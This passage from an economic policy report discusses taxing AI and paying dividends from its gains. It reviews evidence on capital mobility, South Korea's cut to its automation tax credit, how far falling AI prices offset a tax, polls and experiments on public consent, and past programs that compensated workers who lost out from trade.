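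At a roundtable held in February 2026 by KPMG, an accounting firm that advises companies on tax, participants thought AI would intensify existing disputes over where digital companies earn their profits. They also warned that if one country taxed automation alone, it might drive investment away. This risk is greatest for taxes on things that companies can move. Faivre and Cen expect that taxing data centers' electricity or water could lead companies to seek the lowest rates and move computing abroad. An AI company can avoid a tax on the use of AI only by giving up its customers in the country that imposes the tax.

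### Capital that can go anywhere

Trammell and Patel think the problem of borders will become much worse. In their scenario, machines can replace workers in producing everything people value, so nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. The rich save more and earn higher returns, so their share keeps growing. Trammell and Patel conclude that a worldwide, progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

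It has to be worldwide because people care more about where they live than about where their money is. Full automation would also make capital more mobile:

- Investors can move capital by sending new investment elsewhere. Suppose they own equal amounts in two countries, and one of the countries raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and they reinvest all of it in the other country, that country takes around a decade to get twice as much capital as the first. If capital earns 100%, it takes less than a year.
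- Old equipment wears out or becomes obsolete faster. AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year, while a common rule of thumb for capital used to be 5% to 10%.
- A factory that needs no skilled workers can go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or outer space.

Governments can pressure tax havens today because havens are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But in an economy that grows by accumulating machines, a haven that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Governments could tax land instead, since it can't move, but Trammell and Patel estimate that land and other natural resources earn at most about 5% of the world's income, which limits how much such a tax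 could raise.

The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that coordination would not be enough, because savers can escape even a worldwide tax by saving less. Suppose they need a return of 4% after tax. If every country takes a fifth of the return, an investment has to earn 5% before tax, and nobody builds the machines that would have earned between 4% and 5%. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. Albrecht sees a contradiction in assuming that capital grows readily enough to take nearly all income but will not respond to taxes.

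He also doubts that wages will shrink to almost nothing. Fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If they lose 30% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return, the next machine must earn at least 33% a year, however many already exist. If returns fall below that, the stock of machines stops growing. Capital might then take 70% or 80% of income, and the tax's effect on wages would still matter a great deal.

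Albrecht is persuasive about the transition but less so about the end point. His argument concerns wages and leaves out what the government does with the tax revenue. If wages made up only 5% of national income, a dividend worth 10% of that income would leave workers better off even if the tax wiped out their wages. Trammell and Patel accept, however, that the tax would slow growth, and by more than it would today, because saving would be the main source of growth.

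Albrecht also cites the economist Basil Halperin's point that governments could tax consumption instead, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally, would not discourage saving. But they object that it would leave the ownership of capital, and the power that comes with it, with very few people. If people do care more about where they live than about where their capital is, a consumption tax should at least be easier for one country to collect alone.

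People move for tax reasons. When Spain brought back its wealth tax, every region except Madrid charged it. *Wealth Tax Mobility and Tax Coordination* reports that the resulting moves cost regions six times as much in lost income tax as in lost wealth tax. Similarly, a region whose AI tax drives away a developer could lose more in income tax from the developer's engineers than in AI tax.

### Whose consent a national dividend could secure

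A household judges a dividend by what is left after it has paid its share of the tax. If an AI tax gives each household $500 but raises the prices it pays by $200, the household gains only $300, and a household that relies heavily on AI might lose money. A dividend funded by taxing chipmakers' rents would cost most households much less, although people whose pensions are invested in those companies would pay something.

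A national dividend also leaves out people in other countries. Sanders's fund would pay everyone in the United States more than $1,000 a year, but nothing to a translator in Portugal or a call center worker in the Philippines who lost work to American AI models. Shared among everyone in the world, the fund's $350 billion a year would come to a little over $40 each.

Automation may take away poorer countries' chance to catch up with rich ones, as well as jobs. For about 75 years, poorer countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because importing equipment and know-how made their workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or end once machines can run without workers. They think sharing income between countries would then be more valuable than it is today, but call that hope "even more utopian" than a global capital tax.

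AI companies most urgently need the consent of Americans, who can block data centers and elect a Congress that could halt development. A US dividend might win enough support for building to continue, but it would do nothing for most of the people AI displaces, who live in other countries. Their governments could still tax AI use, restrict American models or refuse sites for data centers. They could use the tax to pay their own dividends, but if customers bore most of it, they would mostly be moving money among their own residents.

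## How much such taxes slow adoption

Few countries have taxed automation directly, so the closest evidence comes from changes in tax breaks for machinery, since cutting a tax break raises the cost of a machine much as a tax would. In the main studies, firms reacted strongly to small changes in cost. But AI is getting cheaper so fast that a tax of ordinary size might delay its use by only weeks or months.

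### South Korea's smaller subsidy

In 2002 South Korea began letting firms subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their corporate tax. By 2017 this credit was 7% of the cost for small firms, 5% for medium-sized firms and 3% for large ones. That summer a new government announced a cut, and from 2018 medium-sized firms got 3% and large firms 1%, while small firms still got 7%. On a $100,000 robot, a medium-sized firm's credit fell from $5,000 to $3,000.

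Yoon (2017), in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*, used the label within days, and Tech Wire Asia went further with the headline *South Korea first in world to adopt 'robot tax'*. The label isn't fair, because firms still received public money for buying robots, only less of it. The credit also covered design computers, automatic warehouses and chip-making equipment. According to Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, the government wanted to help smaller firms compete with large ones and was not reacting to automation. She and her co-authors call the change a "quasi-robot tax", which is more accurate because losing $2,000 of subsidy affects the decision to buy a robot in the same way as paying $2,000 of tax.

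Holtmann, Braun and colleagues' study, first released in 2025 as *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, compares robot installations in Korean and Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. After Korea reduced the tax credit, its industries installed 28% to 30% fewer robots a year relative to Japanese industries. A simpler method also shows a fall, but it is not statistically significant. Within Korea, installations fell more in industries where more firms had lost part of the credit.

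The drop in robot purchases looks too large for the credit reduction alone to explain. Losing two percentage points of credit raised the cost of a robot by about 2%, so each 1% increase in cost would have had to cut purchases by roughly 14%. At that rate, a 5% robot tax would cut them by more than half. Installations also began to fall in 2017, when firms could still claim the old credit and had a reason to buy early.

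The firms' accounts also give reason to doubt that the reduced credit alone caused the fall in investment. Compared with similar small firms, medium-sized and large firms cut their investment in all fixed assets by about 3% of their total assets, when the average firm in the sample invested only 6%. Tax records show that no more than about a quarter of large firms used the credit. If the others didn't react, the users must have cut investment by around 12% of their assets, twice what the average firm invested. The government was also reducing tax breaks for safety equipment and for large firms' research at the time, and some firms may have been reacting to all of these cuts together.

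The number of jobs did not detectably change across the affected firms as a whole. It rose by about 4% among older and larger firms, which can usually raise money more easily. Their wage bills hardly moved, which suggests that the new staff were low paid. These firms' sales rose by about 6%, and Braun and her co-authors conclude that the credit had encouraged the firms to buy robots they didn't much need. Younger and smaller firms cut their total investment, with no clear rise in jobs or sales. The job estimates are too imprecise to show that the two groups differed.

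Opponents of robot taxes cite the fall in installations as a warning. One example is *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. It misstates the cut for large firms as 7% to 3%, which doubles the change in price and makes firms look half as price-sensitive.

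### What American tax breaks did to investment

*Bonus depreciation* is usually a partial version of full expensing, in which US firms deduct some of the cost of equipment immediately and the rest over several years. Suppose a firm buys $1 million of computers and pays tax at 35%. Normal deductions save it $350,000 in tax, but because the savings are spread over six tax years, they are worth only $311,000 today at a 7% discount rate. Deducting half the cost immediately raises their value to $331,000. The extra $20,000 is equivalent to a 2% discount on the computers.

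Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, studied this policy with tax returns from more than 120,000 firms. The policy gives a bigger discount on longer-lasting equipment, because firms would otherwise wait longer for the deductions. Zwick and Mahon therefore compared industries that buy mostly long-lived equipment with those that buy mostly short-lived equipment. They estimate that the policy raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as big ones.

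Firms responded mainly to the immediate cash. In the example, the policy cuts the first year's tax bill by an extra $140,000, although the firm would have saved most of that in later years anyway. Loss-making firms, which had to wait for the benefit, did not respond. A tax that firms pay when they buy a machine may therefore slow adoption more than the same amount spread over the machine's life. Most firms pay for AI as they use it, so this effect would probably be weaker for a tax on AI use.

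These estimates compare firms with one another, so they can't show how much total investment rose. For example, they would miss the effect of equipment makers raising prices for everyone. In Europe, by contrast, *Automation and Taxation* (2021) finds no sign that tax changes drove excessive automation, though it examines total tax revenue rather than individual firms' purchases.

### Why cheaper machines can add jobs

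Using confidential census records, Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021) found in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* that bonus depreciation, a tax break for machines, increased both investment and employment in US factories. If machines replaced workers one for one, employment would have fallen. Employment rose most among production workers, who work directly with the machines. Wages and productivity did not grow.

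Curtis and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower costs, which led factories to produce more. Suppose cheaper machines let a factory with 100 workers make each part with 5% less labor. If it also cuts its prices and sells 12% more parts, it needs about 106 workers. If it sells only 2% more, it needs about 97. The second reason is that many machines need operators, so a factory that buys another press may also hire someone to run it.

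A tax on machines could reverse both effects and reduce the number of jobs at the factory. The effect on jobs across the country is harder to judge, because the factory may have taken some of its extra sales from rivals that then needed fewer workers.

Total employment can also rise while some kinds of work disappear. In *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs*, Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang (2021) used differences in when US states adopted a federal tax break for equipment to measure its effects. Eligible firms bought more equipment and employed more skilled workers, but cut routine jobs.

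Robots are closer to AI than presses are, because firms often buy them to do a worker's tasks. Even so, *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) reports that a Japanese tax credit led eligible firms to adopt more robots, and that firms had more workers and higher sales one to three years after adopting them. Some of those firms may have bought robots because they were already growing. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a research review, found that 36% of robot studies supported a positive effect on total employment and 21% a negative one. Of the studies that looked at whether workers were replaced, 87% found that some were.

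Results for robots may not carry over to AI. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages*, Jeong and Jo found that robots tended to reduce jobs and pay in Korean manufacturing, while both grew at manufacturers that adopted AI. Their data start in the late 2010s, so much of the AI they studied was far less capable than today's.

### How quickly falling prices offset a tax

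The average price of a Korean-made robot stayed at about $22,000 from 2017 to 2019, so no fall in price offset the smaller credit. By contrast, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has been falling about 13-fold a year.

Suppose a firm will use AI for a task once it costs $20,000 a year, and the price has just reached that level. A 50% tax raises it to $30,000, so the firm waits. If the price before tax keeps falling 13-fold a year, the price with tax is back to $20,000 after 58 days. For a tax rate *r* and an *f*-fold yearly fall in price, the delay in days is

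365 × ln(1 + *r*) / ln(*f*).

| Yearly fall in price | 5% tax | 50% tax | 100% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 7 days | 58 days | 99 days |
| 5-fold | 11 days | 92 days | 157 days |
| 3.2-fold | 15 days | 126 days | 216 days |

The slower rates are plausible too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall in cost at 5-fold to 10-fold, and cites an estimate of 3.2-fold for one set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says the fall may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it because small, cheap models do especially well on them. Even if the cost falls only 3.2-fold a year, a 50% tax delays the firm by only about four months.

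After that, AI still costs 50% more on any given day than it would without the tax, so some firms are always waiting. But each of them waits 58 days, however long the tax lasts.

This calculation applies only to a tax set as a percentage of the price. A fixed charge per token could permanently rule out uses that are worth less than the charge, but replacing a clerk is unlikely to be one of them. If AI can do a $50,000-a-year clerk's work for $2,000 a year, even a 100% tax leaves the AI $46,000 a year cheaper.

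When the saving is that large, something other than the price of AI must be holding the firm back. It may not trust the AI's answers, or it may need a year to reorganize its records and train its staff. Taxing AI use or making it cheaper has little effect on such delays. Supply can also limit adoption. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so for now a tax may hardly reduce the number sold.

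### Using AI, building data centers and doing research

People who want to slow AI may have different goals, and a single tax affects those goals unequally. A clerk has reason to want firms to adopt AI more slowly, while someone living beside a proposed data center may care only about the building. Anyone worried about dangerous future models would want to slow research.

| Tax | Firms' use of AI | Building data centers | AI research |
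|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of AI sales | Direct effect | Some, through lower demand | Little, because a developer's own use escapes |
| AI chips or servers | Some, through higher prices | Direct effect | Direct effect |
| Data centers' electricity | Small | Small | Small |
| Rents | Almost none | Almost none | Small, if developers pay for research from profits |

Taxing electricity has little effect because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it, so a 10% tax on servers would add about 6% to the total. A tax that raised all operating costs by 10% would add only $90 million a year.

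Rapid growth also limits the effect of such taxes on building computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity is growing 2.6-fold a year. If a tax kept capacity 10% below what it would otherwise have been, capacity would reach any given level about six weeks late.

A tax on computing would also raise the cost of research, but developers' budgets are growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and this spending is rising about fourfold a year. A 10% tax would cost it up to $1 billion a quarter, but its spending grows by 10% in less than four weeks.

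Slower research would affect adoption for longer than a tax on use would, because research is one reason AI gets cheaper. Suppose a tax reduced the yearly fall in price from 13-fold to 10-fold. After two years, AI would cost 69% more than without the tax, and the gap would keep growing. Nobody has measured whether a tax would slow research by that much.

### Whether delay is a cost or a benefit

Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* distinguishes supporters of the tax who want to slow AI from those who want to replace lost tax revenue. A tax that hardly delays adoption would satisfy only the second group.

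The Reason Foundation, which favors free markets, opposes both groups. It argues that a tax on computing would also slow medical advances, translation and engineering, and would make American firms less competitive. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* compares taxing computing to taxing tractors during the agricultural revolution. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) argues that the savings from automation create other jobs and that South Korea should raise its investment credit to 10%.

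The loss depends on whether the tax delays output or prevents it. If AI would add $100 billion a year to a country's output, a 58-day delay costs about $16 billion, once. If the tax drives a factory abroad for good, the country loses the factory's output every year. ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) makes the second argument, that slower adoption "does not preserve domestic jobs in the long run" because firms invest where they can raise productivity faster.

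To prove their case, critics would have to show that a tax of realistic size makes firms leave or lose customers to foreign rivals. The Korean study does not measure this. South Korea still had about 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, among the highest figures in the world, but robots last for years, so the number would fall slowly even if firms bought fewer. The risk also varies between businesses, since a software company competes with foreign rivals and a local nursing home doesn't.

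Supporters of delay have to show that it lasts long enough for people to use it. If firms automate too much, as some of the models discussed earlier suggest, slower adoption may be valuable in itself. Otherwise, delay helps only if workers use it to retrain or retire, or governments use it to set up help for them, and 58 days is too short for any of these. A percentage tax would need a rate of 16,800% to give a clerk two years to retrain if the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, or 2,400% if it falls 5-fold.

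Legislatures are unlikely to pass such a tax, which would in effect ban AI for most work. A government that wants to give clerks two years could instead pay them while they retrain. A 50% tax on the $2,000 of AI that replaces a clerk would raise $1,000 a year toward that pay, so most of the money would have to come from other sources.

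## Does sharing the gains raise support for AI?

Even a tax that hardly slows AI could matter politically if it made people more willing to accept AI. Most polls don't test this, because they cover only whether AI companies should pay. A few surveys and experiments measure attitudes toward AI itself.

### Polls on sharing AI wealth

Senator Sanders's plan to take half of AI companies' stock is popular. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% of US adults supported it in June when the question left out his name, and 64% when it included his name. Verasight randomly assigned each of 1,690 respondents to one version. If about half saw each version, each figure has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the gap between them could be chance. Without Sanders's name, 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans supported the plan,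 while Republican support was 48% when he was named.

The question was about legislation that would "require" the transfer to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight paid for the survey itself, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), and doesn't report showing respondents any arguments against the plan. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists several that might have changed some answers: the transfer could discourage investment or drive AI development abroad, and the plan would solve the wrong problem if AI destroys few jobs. TNW adds that redistribution usually polls better as a general idea than as a detailed plan.

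In the same survey, 81% wanted the government to have the authority to block the release of a risky AI system. Since 69% also wanted the stock transfer, at least about half of adults must want both. For them, owning part of the AI companies doesn't remove the need for government control. They may also be wary of offers from the companies. Only 9% of respondents thought AI companies propose regulations mainly to protect the public, while 43% thought they do so mainly to benefit themselves.

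The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The project worked with Windfall Trust, an organization that promotes sharing AI's economic benefits. Asked why people should share in those benefits, 46% of participants chose the answer that AI is built on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs, and 13% as payment for personal data that companies used without consent. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and 67% were under 35. The project says the survey was not a representative opinion poll.

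Given a choice between a society that guarantees jobs and one that guarantees an income, 52% of these participants chose jobs and 39% chose income. If AI automated many jobs, 57% would want free public services for their community, and 10% would want cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and 9% wanted government grants or better services. The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. In the survey, 56% distrusted their own government, and nearly half named corruption as a concern about any such fund. A dividend might therefore win less support if a distrusted government paid it out.

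Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (October 2026) reported polling in US battleground states in which voters objected more to campaign money from the AI industry than to money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby. Voters can distrust the industry's donations regardless of their views on AI or on taxing it.

### Polls on slowing AI down

Many Americans want less AI, or at least slower and safer AI. Just before the November midterms, Mousicos (2026) reported in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, though someone can hold that view and still be content with today's chatbots. Most voters also want the government to write new AI regulations, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks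 Seriously* (2026).

Data centers are even less popular. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC report in which 63% of the electorate did not want an AI data center nearby and 13% supported one. Democrats, who are the most in favor of taking half the companies' stock, were also the most opposed to data centers, with 80% against and 4% in favor. This doesn't refute the argument for sharing the gains, because nobody has received a dividend yet.

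The same CNBC report also shows that people can support AI development but oppose a data center near their home. Nearly 55% of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Yet only 29% of MAGA supporters would support a data center within ten miles of their home, while 40% would oppose one.

In other countries too, people tend to put safety first. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of made-up plans for regulating AI (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The plans varied at random in whether they favored safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People chose plans that favored safety 12 percentage points more often than plans that favored innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other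 two features. The preference for safety was statistically significant in every country except China, where it fell just short. None of the plans offered anyone money, so the study can't show how much safety people would give up for a dividend.

### Fear for one's job and demand for redistribution

Experiments can test cause and effect better than polls because they vary one thing at random and compare the groups. Several have tested whether fear of automation makes people want more redistribution, but supporters of sharing need to know whether sharing the gains makes people more supportive of AI.

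Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 US workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation in the next ten years. The average answer was 35%. Some workers then saw an estimate for their own occupation, based on other workers' guesses in an earlier survey. Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above their own guess wanted an income tax rate 4 points higher and a basic income more than twice as large. They became more likely to say they would join a union, but no more likely to say they would retrain.

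The Bocconi University economist Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that attributing layoffs to machines did not change support for retraining, financial help for displaced workers, higher taxes on firms or tighter regulation of them. She had 2,977 US adults read a news-style article about a food company laying off a fifth of its staff. Some versions said machines would replace the workers, and the control version gave no reason. Close to three quarters of the control group already supported retraining and financial help, so support for those two policies had limited room to rise.

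The two results are consistent if people ask for more when their own job is threatened. Golin and Rauh gave people a number for their own occupation. Ladreit's readers learned about a factory where they did not work. They became more worried about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

Even when workers feel threatened by AI, some may prefer restricting it to receiving money. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI doing the task they performed most often. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. This conflicts with Golin and Rauh's result.

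### What makes automation seem acceptable

Ladreit's article also affected what people thought of automation. In the control group, 35.7% said firms are justified in replacing people with robots if the robots do better work at lower cost. The share was 4.2 points higher among people who had read that machines caused the layoffs, though their views on taxes and aid were the same.

Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, found the same split in a study of about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US. One group read only about the jobs and wages that would be lost when a firm adopted a new technology. A second read a vague description of some job losses, some job gains and possibly lower prices. A third saw tables with numbers for each of these effects. The second and third groups thought the firm's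 decision fairer than the first did, and the second thought it fairest. But all three gave much the same support to automation taxes, basic income, retraining and other policies.

In both studies, opinions about automation changed while opinions about taxes did not. Neither shows whether a tax would change opinions about automation.

Magistro and colleagues also varied each number in their tables at random, which shows what people cared about most. Price had the largest effect, with people much more likely to call automation fair if it made the product 20% to 50% cheaper. They also responded to the number of jobs lost or gained, and to wage cuts but not wage increases. Lower prices share the gains without a tax. If customers ended up paying a tax on AI, they would lose part of the price cut that did most to make automation look fair, and a dividend would have to make up for that.

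Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, came closer to measuring consent to AI itself. He showed pairs of AI systems, which he called algorithms, to 932 people in five countries and asked which of each pair the government should prohibit. He varied the systems' features at random. The table shows how each feature changed the rate at which people chose to prohibit a system, in percentage points.

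| Country | High risk to your job | Creates new jobs | Takes data without consent | Discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +15 | −13 | +22 | +17 |
| United Kingdom | +11 | −14 | +14 | +10 |
| Chile | +11 | −9 | No clear effect | +9 |
| China | +7 | −13 | +9 | No clear effect |
| India | +7 | −7 | +8 | No clear effect |

The Indian figure for job risk is for a "somewhat high" risk, and the figures for new jobs in India and data in China are only weakly significant. The samples were small and came from online panels in 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. Because respondents had to prohibit one system from each pair, the results show which system they disliked more, not how many of them wanted to prohibit either.

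Still, economic benefits reduced the demand for a ban in all five countries. The prospect of new jobs for society in general changed opinion about as much as a risk to the respondent's own job. But Ehret also estimated how people would treat a system that took private data, discriminated and was impossible to understand, even though it created jobs and threatened none. People were no less likely than average to prohibit it in any country, and in Germany they were more likely. The study had no feature for redistribution, so it doesn't show whether a dividend would reduce demand for a ban as much as new jobs did.

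### Promising to promote AI and protect workers

Politicians who favor sharing the gains usually promise both progress and protection. Battiston and colleagues tested a promise of this kind in late 2024 on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Each person read one of three fictional political statements or none at all:

- The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote automation and AI.
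- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement said that either could happen, and promised to do both.

Of the people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points, while the balanced one raised it by 4.0 and the pessimistic one by 6.7. People who read the pessimistic statement were also more likely to want a robot tax than those who read the optimistic one.

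Support for innovation tax credits is the best available sign of support for more AI. The balanced statement, which warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, raised support for the credits by 3.6 points, compared with 3.3 for the optimistic statement, which promised workers nothing. The promise therefore seems to have added little, though the warning may have offset its effect. An experiment that gave people the same forecast with and without the promise would isolate the promise's effect.

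Respondents could also choose to sign a petition based on one of the three statements. About 43% said they would, but only around 3% of the sample went on to sign on Change.org. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition (promotion with protection), 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. A compromise therefore looks popular among the few who signed, but this doesn't show that the protection changed anyone's mind about AI.

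### A bonus for workers who use the technology

Only one of these experiments offered people money connected with automation and then asked what they thought of the technology. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective*, Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, over half of them American, in January 2024. Workers imagined that their employer was about to give them a new technology called Alpha, and they all saw the same message board about what it might do. One group learned nothing more, another learned they could give input on how best to use Alpha, and a third learned they would get a bonus if Alpha made them more productive.

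The workers then rated how they expected Alpha to affect their own job, including their pay, control over their work, chances to learn and job security. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, the average was 3.20 with no offer. The bonus raised it by 0.05, a small but statistically significant change, equivalent to one worker in twenty moving up by one point while the rest stayed the same. The offer of a say lowered the average by 0.03, which was not statistically significant.

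Some of the bonus's effect is almost automatic, since people who have just learned about a bonus will probably expect higher pay. But the bonus also made workers more optimistic about their job security, which nobody had promised them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that workers may see a firm that pays bonuses as financially healthy and willing to invest in its staff, or may expect to do well with the technology and become harder to replace. If the first explanation is right, the money helped because of what workers inferred about their employer, and they might not infer the same about a government they distrust.

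Having a say may still matter. Workers only read that they could give input, and many may have doubted that anyone would listen. Those who already felt valued by their employer rated automation about 0.09 points higher than others with similar jobs and attitudes, nearly twice the effect of the bonus. This is only a correlation, and people who are happy at work may be hopeful about most things. But real influence, such as the public votes that Bearer-Friend and Polcz want in AI companies, could have a larger effect than a sentence in a survey.

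Amazon sponsored the survey, and the polling firm Ipsos carried it out. The MIT research team says it designed the survey and did the research independently, though it also received support from a joint MIT and Amazon research program. Amazon uses many robots in its warehouses, so it would benefit from evidence that modest bonuses make workers welcome them. The study provides little such evidence because the effect was so small.

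A workplace bonus is also very different from a national dividend. The bonus goes to people who keep their jobs and use the technology well, so a displaced clerk would get nothing. It gives workers a reason to want AI to work well in their own office, while a dividend of $1,000 a year would be the same whether it did or not. The survey also did not ask about halting the development of more powerful AI, and a worker who expects Alpha to be good for her own job may still want Congress to do that.

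The survey allows a rough comparison between countries that already share income to different degrees. After adjusting for differences between the workers and their jobs, Armstrong and colleagues found no clear link between strong safety nets and optimism about automation. Without that adjustment, workers in countries with strong safety nets were more optimistic. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, which have such safety nets, workers who expected automation to improve their job security outnumbered those who expected the opposite by 9 to 20 percentage points. In Australia and the UK the difference was 1 point, and in the United States the pessimists led by 5.

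### How to test a national dividend

None of these experiments randomly offered people a national share of AI's gains and then measured support for continued AI development. Ehret asked about prohibiting AI but offered no money. Armstrong and colleagues offered money from an employer and asked only about the worker's own job. Battiston and colleagues tested a national promise, but paired each version with a different forecast. Together the studies make it plausible that people accept automation more readily when they expect to gain from it, but they give no good estimate of how many people a dividend would win over.

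A more direct experiment could give four groups the same description of AI's benefits and dangers. One group would read nothing more, another would also read about a guaranteed $1,000 dividend, a third about strict safety rules, and the last about both. The researchers would then ask people whether AI development should continue, whether they would accept a data center nearby, and whether they believed the payments would arrive. Comparing the groups would show whether the dividend or the safety rules raised support more, and whether the dividend worked only alongside the rules.

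The study would have to be large, because an effect as big as that of Armstrong and colleagues' bonus, relative to how much people's answers vary, would move support for AI from 50% to only about 53%. Researchers would need roughly 3,600 people in each of four groups, or more than 14,000 in total, to have a four in five chance of detecting that change. A 1,690-person poll split four ways would probably miss it. Even the larger study would measure reactions to a promise, and people may respond differently to a payment they receive.

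## Past attempts to win consent by compensating losers

Governments have compensated people for losses from trade, carbon taxes and new machines, and Alaska has paid its residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982. How people voted and behaved in these cases is better evidence than their answers about a hypothetical dividend, although none of the payments involved AI.

### Social insurance and open trade

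In 1982 the political scientist John Ruggie argued that Western governments had opened their economies after the Second World War in return for policies that protected their own people from the consequences, a bargain he called "embedded liberalism". The economist Dani Rodrik showed in 1998 that countries with more trade tend to have larger governments, and explained the extra spending as insurance against shocks from the world market.

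Rodrik's correlation doesn't show that the spending made voters accept trade. Most public spending has little to do with trade, and small countries tend to trade more and have larger governments relative to their economies.

Election results are a better test of whether compensation wins consent. In *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, Foster and Frieden examined 189 Western European elections from 1990 to 2017, along with voter surveys. Populist parties did worse where governments spent more on the unemployed. Foster and Frieden estimate that raising labor market spending to 25% above the average lowers a typical voter's chance of supporting a populist party from 13% to 7%, and that a 20% cut from 1995 levels raises that chance by six percentage points.

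Foster and Frieden make no strong claim about cause, because a country's politics may shape both its welfare spending and its votes. A vote for a populist party also isn't necessarily a vote against trade. They find that the link between spending and votes is strongest for programs that replace lost income. Many governments have moved money from these programs into training and childcare, which may do little for older workers. The fifty-five-year-old clerk would probably see little use in a retraining course either.

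### US aid for workers who lose jobs to imports

The United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Three or more workers, their employer or their union could petition the Department of Labor, which decided whether trade had caused the job losses. If it agreed, the workers could apply for retraining and income support.

In 2011 the political scientist Yotam Margalit tested whether this aid affected votes. He compared how George W. Bush's vote share changed between 2000 and 2004 in different parts of the country. Job losses hurt Bush more when foreign competition had caused them, but the damage was smaller where the government had approved more of the displaced workers for aid.

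This is some of the most direct evidence that compensation can soften a political reaction, but the government did not approve petitions at random. In data from 1980 to 2005, petitions from Democratic states became about 10% less likely to succeed when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, as it did in 2001. Places with few approvals may therefore have been turning against Bush for other reasons.

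Later research is less clear about votes. Political scientists who followed individual voters through the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections found that nearby trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but hardly changed how they voted. The aid may have had more effect on politicians. *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution and the Political Viability of Free Trade* (2014) looks at votes in Congress on eleven trade agreements. It estimates that a large increase (one standard deviation) in the aid a representative could expect raised the chance of a vote in favor by just over 3 percentage points.

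The effects were modest partly because the aid reached few people. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated in 2013 that government payments in an area rose by about $58 a person for each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker. Only about 23 cents of that was trade adjustment aid. Disability and retirement benefits rose far more, and most people who go on disability benefits never return to work.

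Economists also disagree about how much the program helped the workers it did reach. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants were still earning less than similar unemployed workers four years later. Benjamin Hyman then compared workers whose petitions happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. He estimated that the aid raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. Congress let the program lapse in July 2022, and the Department of Labor stopped approving new groups of workers.

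A similar program for AI would have trouble finding the people it was meant for. Workers who lose their jobs when a factory closes can sign a petition together, but a graduate who was never hired because of AI has no former employer to name in one.

### Carbon rebates that people overlooked

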